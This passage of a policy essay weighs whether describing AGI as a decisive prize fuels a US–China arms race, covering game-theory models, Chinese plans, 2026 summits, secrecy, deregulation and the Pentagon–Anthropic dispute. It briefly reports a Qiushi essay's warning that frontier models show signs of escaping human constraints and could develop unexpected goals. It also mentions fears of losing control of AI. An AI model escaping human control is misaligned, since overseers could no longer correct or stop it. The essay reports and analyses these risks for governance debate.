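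A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it, and a rival could catch up by stealing the leader's models. The much tighter security that Aschenbrenner wants would protect the lead, but it would also close off the rival's least violent way of keeping up. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival that can't steal the models has more reason to attack.

His argument works best for a country that is already well ahead and has a rival that isn't desperate. It gives that country a reason to protect its lead and use some of it to work on safety. It is a much weaker reason to speed up to gain a lead, because the rival may speed up as well, and both would then take extra risks without changing the gap between them. *Against racing to AGI* adds that even the first country to develop AGI may not gain a decisive advantage, so taking those risks may bring no reward.

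### What the models leave out

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If mutual restraint in the worked example is worth 45 instead of 60, racing alone at *p* = 0.5 is again better than mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Nobody knows what value a real government would assign to mutual restraint, or whether its officials would agree on one. The example also gives both states the same payoffs and the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues make the same simplification, and say that differing perceptions could change the strategies countries choose.

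States are also not single rational actors. A president may care about the next election, a general about the next war and a company about its next round of funding. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. A leader who hopes for that has a personal reason to hurry, separate from the national interest.

The models also take beliefs as given, so they can't show that governance researchers caused them. We can't tell which game governments are playing just by watching them race, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma and a suspicious government in a trust dilemma would behave the same way. Only the suspicious one would stop if its rival could convince it that nobody else was racing. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for selfish people, although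 those doing it say they are racing.

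## Whether China is racing and how it hears American rhetoric

Many people in Washington assume that China is racing to AGI. If they are wrong, the United States has less reason to race than they think.

Critics of the race narrative usually argue that China isn't racing, but that American talk could make it start. These claims are in some tension, because American officials and executives have talked about an AI race since 2017, and in 2024 an official commission urged Congress to fund a race to AGI. Good evidence that China isn't racing is therefore also evidence that this talk hasn't made it race yet.

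### A race with one competitor

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book on AI, that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world started out as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quoted the chapter at length before the book came out.

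In his account, almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West, and many of them stand to gain from it. The story doesn't match how people in China describe AI. He does think there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous because it could come true. Describing AI as too powerful for a rival to have gives governments a reason to hurry and cut corners. He also worries that officials will disagree sharply about what is at stake. Some will push for superintelligence and a lasting advantage over every other country. Others will consider this fantasy but take some of the same steps to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about what the bombs could do.

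The worry about misunderstanding between governments doesn't fit well with the charge that researchers fuel an arms race by describing AGI as a decisive prize. If such misunderstanding is dangerous, someone has to explain superintelligence to the government that doesn't take it seriously.

The claim that China is racing also isn't false just because Americans make it. If China did have a large AGI program, American analysts would probably be the first to write about it in public. China's plans and behavior are better evidence than the nationality of the people making the claim.

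### How Washington could start a real race

Rendall and colleagues largely accept Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. They think only Washington is promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that China may feel compelled to join in if the story takes hold. They see three risks in goading Beijing into a race.

The United States could lose. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the one that started the race.

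A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a country that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war, and one that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which makes a crisis there more dangerous. The technology analyst Paul Triolo also worries about Taiwan in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, and argues that winner-takes-all thinking has taken hold in Washington.

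The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether, which Rendall and colleagues consider potentially far worse. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on it. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

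These are good reasons not to race, but they don't show that American rhetoric would make China race. Rendall and colleagues make a plausible prediction that it would, but offer little evidence.

Rendall and colleagues' discussion of war contains a better argument for the charge. They doubt that either country would attack the other's data centers soon, partly because leaders with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. If they are right, this disbelief helps prevent an attack, and a convincing description of AGI as a decisive prize would weaken that protection. They add that the same disbelief may lead governments to underestimate the danger from AI itself.

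### What Beijing has planned and paid for

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, and according to Transformer it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to get a technology into as many industries as possible. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to promise that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained a great deal from electricity, but no country won it as a prize for developing it first.

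These documents are easy to misread in translation. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. An American who searches Chinese plans for "AGI" may therefore mistake passages about versatile software for passages about human-level AI.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. It is unclear whether the country's top leaders want AGI.

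China's behavior also suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize computing power, a step it considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, far less than the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that nothing yet resembles the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

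But the evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than it looks. The United States hasn't centralized its computing power either, so the same test would suggest that Washington isn't racing. China may also be spending little because it can't afford to race, rather than because it doesn't want to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on AGI and ever more computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money.

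The plans are better evidence, because a government that wanted thousands of local officials and companies to race to AGI would have to tell them to. But a small secret program wouldn't appear in them.

Transformer's article also isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, since it draws on a paper he co-wrote. But The Wire China and Axios reach similar conclusions. So does an essay in the policy journal American Affairs, which finds that perhaps the most influential view in China treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

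### The case that China does want AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, interprets the same record very differently. Its paper *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces China's interest in AGI to a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi Jinping treated breakthroughs at the frontier of AI as a source of national power. From 2020, Beijing's city government and several provinces wrote AGI into their programs. Jamestown also says the August 2025 AI+ plan set targets linked to AGI.

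This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that the plan never mentions AGI. Both can be right if the plan sets targets that Jamestown's analysts regard as steps toward AGI, but then the link to AGI is their interpretation. Jamestown's stronger argument is that Chinese leaders see frontier research and wide adoption as supporting each other, so a plan full of adoption targets doesn't show that they have given up on frontier research.

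Georgetown's CSET thinks Americans may be looking for the wrong signs that China is pursuing AGI. CSET's *China’s Embodied AI* documents government support for "embodied" AI, which works through machines such as robots and drones. China wants it partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, spending on data centers is a poor measure of how hard China is trying to build AGI.

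*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks a surprise breakthrough could bring China close to AGI first, and he cites its progress in robotics. In that case, he wants Washington to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or even physical attacks could stop China from getting there. The possibility of such a breakthrough is a reason to worry about what China could do, but it is weak evidence about what its government is trying to do. Chinese officials who read the recommendation would have good reason to worry about the United States.

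Chinese companies' ambitions are much clearer. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that researchers and executives discuss the goal openly, while policymakers don't seem focused on a race.

By November 2026, some of these companies were also talking about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they accept part of the mechanism I. J. Good described but don't expect it to produce the prize Bostrom described.

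Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also let anyone download their main models. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), a commentary published in Chinese, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth in an independent comparison of 189 models in July. A company that expected a small lead to turn into permanent dominance would be foolish to give its work to rivals. But giving models away is a sensible way for a follower to win users, and the companies could stop at any time.

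It seems that leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and that the government supports some research that could lead to it. But the public evidence doesn't show that the government is trying to reach AGI before the United States to gain lasting dominance. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* similarly argued that a race hadn't started, although the rhetoric had shifted toward one and some people believed it had.

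### What Chinese readers made of American texts

The most direct evidence of how American rhetoric affects China is a remark made at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

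This suggests that a hostile foreign document can strengthen those in any government who want more speed over those who want more caution, which is a subtler harm than provoking a Chinese crash program. But the evidence is one remark by an unnamed person, relayed by an American who was already critical of the race framing. The Action Plan's definition of winning also doesn't involve AGI, so any harm came from ordinary talk of dominance.

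Zhou writes that the United States treats AI as an important tool of national security and is tightening state control over it. His examples include the Stargate project, which he describes as an attempt to consolidate the American advantage, and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he sees as a sign of deep conflict within the government. An outside reader can draw these conclusions from American policy with little need for a theory of AGI.

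Zhou also writes that the world's major countries see AI as a field in which to seize the commanding heights of future development. So Chinese writers do use the language of competition, though a country that takes the commanding heights can later lose them.

Chinese reactions to Trump's new name for AI were muted. After the September summit, the White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. Even if Xi did agree, a long essay on AI governance in the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, used the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout in November.

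That may be because superintelligence sounds more alarming in Chinese discussions. A China Daily interview, which appeared in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* under the headline "Better slow than sorry", describes AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something like a living being, with thoughts that people might not understand or be able to control. Someone who holds this view can want AGI very much without wanting to be first to superintelligence.

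Chinese media have also published foreign warnings. *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (Zhang, 2026) is an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, who had just spoken at a forum near Beijing. Miailhe wants the United States and China to agree on shared limits, starting with ways to detect and report accidents. He also praised China's latest AI safety framework, from September 2026, for naming loss of control as a risk. An official website republished his views about three weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, though they aren't the government's own.

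### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

On November 16, *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

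The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan argues that no country can handle any of these dangers alone. The essay doesn't call for slower development, and it ends by comparing AI to a magnificent horse that people must learn to ride. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress. But Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated the warning eleven days later, so it wasn't a slip.

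In securitization theory's terms, Qing Yuan presents humanity as what is in danger. The essay also accuses "certain countries" of treating too much of AI as a national security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan blames this behavior for destroying the trust that the major powers would need to control military AI or assess risks together.

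The *Qiushi* essay probably drew the idea of an intelligence explosion from Western research. It describes the explosion as a shared danger and doesn't mention the possibility that the first country to get there would rule the others. Trump, by contrast, embraced the idea of a prize and dismissed the danger. This difference is some evidence against the claim that writing about fast takeoff naturally leads governments to race.

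The *Qiushi* essay isn't strong evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since the journal publishes what the Party wants people to read. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it has an obvious interest in describing AI as a problem for everyone and export controls as an obstacle to solving it. Its leaders could believe in a decisive prize and still approve the essay. Some readers also think the essay expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

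### From Washington to Shenzhen

The U.S. and Chinese governments were talking about AI throughout the autumn. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that they had just held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

Xi was in Washington that week for a summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the summit and that it would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a dialogue about risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents.

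The summit produced no binding agreement. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation where it was, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries share a risk but that competition looms.

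Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the *Qiushi* essay appeared. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but not what it meant. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little. The United States had tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

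### Does the diplomacy count against the charge?

In mid-September Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, and less than two weeks later he agreed to a dialogue with China. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that describing AGI as a decisive prize fuels arms races, because a president can evidently use such rhetoric and still negotiate. The idea of superintelligence may even have helped put the subject on the agenda, since the dialogue is named after it.

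But these agreements would have been easy to make even during an all-out race. Neither government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack, so both benefit from a way to report incidents. Nothing they have announced requires either side to slow down or let inspectors into its data centers. The talks might also have gone further if American leaders had described AI differently over the previous decade. The remark in Shanghai suggests that the rhetoric does harm inside China that wouldn't be visible in the results of a summit.

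Clear evidence that American rhetoric makes China race could include Beijing pooling the country's computing power, making AGI a national goal with a deadline, or telling companies to stop releasing their models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions two possible early signs. China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and its government has reportedly warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. But the travel warning reportedly reflects a fear that Americans might press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. That fear comes from general hostility between the countries and doesn't require anyone in Beijing to believe that AGI is a decisive prize.

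The effects of American rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of American policy. Qing Yuan's complaints are about export controls and exclusive clubs. Losing access to chips hurts Chinese laboratories and gives Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, whether American officials are thinking of superintelligence or ordinary weapons. If describing AGI as a decisive prize has pushed China toward a race at all, it has probably done so mainly by helping to justify measures like these.

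The rhetoric may affect Americans more than it affects China. In a trust dilemma, believing that a rival is likely to race is enough to make a state race. Sheehan's greatest concern about the race narrative is that it gives American policymakers an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants.

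## What follows: secrecy, weaker rules and concentrated control

A mistaken picture of what China wants can change how the United States governs AI at home, whether or not China reacts. Anton Leicht, who described how predictions of a security takeover can fulfill themselves, also set out what such a takeover would cost. Leicht lists five costs:

- Outsiders lose influence. Officials can dismiss critical experts by saying they haven't seen the secret capabilities, and can keep a decision from the public by calling it a matter of national security.
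- The change is hard to undo. Secrets stay secret, contractors defend their position and the Pentagon defends its budget.
- Conflict becomes more likely, because countries shut out of the best AI might fight before a rival's advantage becomes decisive.
- American industry suffers as competition shrinks and venture capital dries up.
- Safety suffers, because the competition becomes military and hurried developers cut corners.

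All five were predictions when Leicht published them in March 2025. Events since then bear mainly on secrecy and safety rules.

### Secrecy with and without classification

Classification limits information to people with a security clearance. Scientists without one can't check whether a secret test of an AI model makes sense, and scientists with one can't publish what they find.

The US order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity applies this to frontier models. The White House told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

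The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but they worried about secrecy and favoritism. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, they point out that the public can't see the NSA's benchmark, and that officials who help choose which companies get early access to a model can favor some companies over others. So far, the favoritism is only a prediction. Some of the secrecy has an obvious justification, since a detailed test of whether a model can break into computers might teach people how to do it.

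The best-documented case of secrecy in 2026 involved a company rather than a spy agency. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied internal data from Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

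Later that month, a British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The difference between public and private versions can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early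 warning threshold.

Fear of helping competitors, including other American companies, was enough to produce this secrecy. Nobody classified any of the material, so it isn't evidence that treating AI as a security matter produces secrecy. Anthropic may also have had a safety motive, since publishing the details might have sped up an industry that Amodei wanted to slow down. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, whereas a classified study might have stayed secret altogether.

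But the redacted evidence concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders need to know to judge whether AGI could be a decisive prize. A company that believes it could be has a strong reason to hide that evidence.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling AI safety oversight makes a country more secure by letting it get ahead of its rivals. People who hold this belief think every month gained matters more than any risk that oversight could remove. They want to win the race and then write the rules from a position of strength.

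Abiri asks whether deregulation would help a country in a race, without arguing about whether there is one. He thinks it would help only if three things were true.

Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gets a lead that soon disappears.

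Rules would also have to slow developers down. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report working faster under well-designed ones. He acknowledges, though, that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules.

Finally, the extra speed would have to make the country safer overall. Abiri expects it to make the country less safe, through cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

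His argument that leads are short-lived works well against an ordinary technology race, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects an intelligence explosion and thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if it comes at the right moment. Describing AGI as a decisive prize therefore weakens one of the best objections to the Regulation Sacrifice. This is a more specific way for the description to weaken safety rules than making officials nervous about China.

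The argument has had mixed success in changing the law. On returning to office, Trump rescinded Biden's AI order and called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would lose to China without it, but it didn't become law.

Abiri sees a similar but weaker pattern in China. The government's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments. He admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. Rules can also weaken for other reasons, since governments want industries to grow and companies lobby against regulation with or without a foreign rival.

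### An order postponed for twelve days

On May 21, 2026, President Trump cited the race with China as his reason for not signing a safety measure, an order on AI and cybersecurity. He had invited technology executives to the White House to watch him sign it that day, but called off the signing hours beforehand, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

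The order would hardly have slowed anyone. Most of it told the government to improve its own computer security. One section invited developers to let officials examine powerful models before release, but it explicitly did not authorize a mandatory license or permit.

Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead.

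The race was the public justification for postponing the signing, but it may not have been what changed Trump's mind. One source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony, while Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) credited lobbying.

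He signed the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22. The important difference was that the signed version asked developers to give the government access up to 30 days ahead, down from 90 in the draft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If the race argument caused that change, the government lost up to two months of testing time under a voluntary program.

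Security worries had also driven the push for the order. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called the heads of big banks to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Officials moved toward testing because they feared what the technology could do, but their fear of a foreign rival led them away from it. This supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that the effect of security talk depends on what is presented as the threat.

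Later proposals for federal oversight also struggled. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reports that progress had stalled by late August on an order to create a public-private body to supervise model releases. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's September rejection of a slowdown to his view of AI as a contest with China, and says some of his allies thought the warnings were overblown or self-serving.

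The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump instead offered a voluntary accord, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. He has repeatedly cited the race as a reason to avoid binding rules, which is an observed effect of the rhetoric, at least on how he defends his policy. It is much less certain whether he would have accepted binding rules without a Chinese competitor, given his general views on regulation.

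### Safety standards for military AI

The armed forces and the nuclear industry have long-established, demanding methods for deciding whether a machine is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the idea of an AI arms race is helping to displace these methods.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, separated the question of how likely a technology is to hurt people, which experts estimate, from the question of how much of that risk to accept, which society then decides through its elected representatives and regulators. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

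Engineers turn such limits into targets for particular systems. On one widely used scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the loosest level at most once in ten. The developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting.

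Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping safety terms but changing their definitions. Some companies promise that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating what probability of one is acceptable. Others test a model on general puzzles and tasks, which reveals little about whether it can safely help choose targets.

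The arms-race idea becomes an excuse for putting quick use of AI ahead of proving that it works, on the grounds that falling behind China is the greatest danger. Khlaaf and Myers West think this could leave American forces weaker, because military systems built on commercial models inherit those models' vulnerabilities, which an adversary could exploit. In the AI Now Institute's announcement of the paper, Khlaaf objects that life-or-death decisions are passing to people "with little public accountability".

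Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models for defense. It tested general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety methods, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and didn't recommend them for operations.

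The change in methods has been observed, but the harm is still a prediction. Khlaaf and Myers West don't identify an accident, or a system the Pentagon approved that older standards would have rejected. Their doubts about what AI can do have also become less convincing since 2025, though a very capable model can still fail unexpectedly.

Their history also complicates their explanation, because Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Fear of a rival therefore doesn't have to lower safety standards. It may do so for AI because nobody has yet set limits comparable to those for nuclear power, which leaves companies to define safety for themselves.

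### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also use security powers against a company that wants to limit how its AI is used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the events on the appeals court's opinion.

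In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

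Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also reported. The majority found "ample support" for the claim of a national-security risk and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

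On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the president's administration in three major cases since 2018.

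Of these cases, this one comes closest to textbook securitization because, by Anthropic's account, Hegseth's urgent measure bypassed the normal procedure. Anthropic has lost government business, but the wider effect, that other companies will drop their own limits for fear of the same treatment, is mostly a prediction. OpenAI accepted the language Anthropic had refused, but doing so also won it a contract, so fear may not have been its motive.

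It is much harder to blame the description of AGI as a decisive prize. A military that relies on a supplier's software would worry about that supplier's power to restrict or alter it even without any talk of superintelligence. The designation also removed one of the leading American models from the Pentagon's own systems, which a government racing for AGI would have good reason to avoid. It didn't give the government control of Claude, and Anthropic could keep selling the model to other customers.

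### An industry still in private hands

Despite the talk of national survival, private companies still build the most advanced American models, decide when to release them and sell them to the public. Leicht had cited computers and the internet as technologies that are very important to governments but stayed mostly commercial. The June order fits that pattern because it relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any power to license models. Nothing like the government-run Project that Aschenbrenner predicted has appeared.

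Chip controls have also loosened at times. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the U.S. government had promised to let it resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The administration then tightened restrictions again before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Leicht's warning that security measures are hard to undo may hold for secrets and defense contracts, but it clearly doesn't hold for every export control.

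Attention from security agencies can bring benefits too. The June order set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and made protecting American AI from theft a national policy. Early access to a dangerous model gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Like most of the harms, these benefits are predictions, since ordering a clearinghouse isn't evidence that it works.

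Formal testing was under way before the order. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had announced agreements with leading laboratories to test their models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without an official process, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that nobody else could see.

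## What earlier arms races and warnings show

Most of the harms that critics expect from describing AGI as a decisive prize haven't happened yet, so the history of earlier weapons is some of the best evidence about them. Scientists and strategists have warned governments before that an enemy might soon have a decisive weapon, and some of those warnings led to crash programs. Scientists have also tried to prevent arms races by warning that a weapon endangered everyone, but they usually failed.

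### The fear of a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in an August 1939 letter that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb might be possible, and that Germany might be interested in one.

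Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay for people who work on AI risk, draws on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg to retell the story of the scientists who feared a German atomic bomb. They thought that even a temporary German monopoly would serve Hitler's plans for conquest. They were describing a decisive prize, and they had good reason to think Germany was ahead.

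Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the country's economic output.

In June 1942, Hitler's government decided against a similar effort. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading physicist, also couldn't rule out that the reaction would ignite the atmosphere. Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious wartime program either, so no other country was racing the United States to build a bomb.

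By late 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had learned that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. The others kept working, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, although Japan had never been the reason for building them.

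The Manhattan Project is the best historical support for the charge that researchers fuel arms races by describing a technology as decisive. Scientists told the American government that an atomic bomb would be decisive, and the government believed them and started a crash program to beat Germany, which wasn't racing. Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because it would have been hard to justify spending so much in peacetime. That estimate is a guess, but it fits the fact that the Soviet Union relied heavily on stolen American work to build its own bomb by 1949.

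In a 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Christian Ruhl say that the scientists' decision may still have been right, given how little anyone in America knew about the German program. If there had been even a 10% chance of Hitler getting the bomb first, few people would have advised Roosevelt to wait for better information.

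### The missile gap

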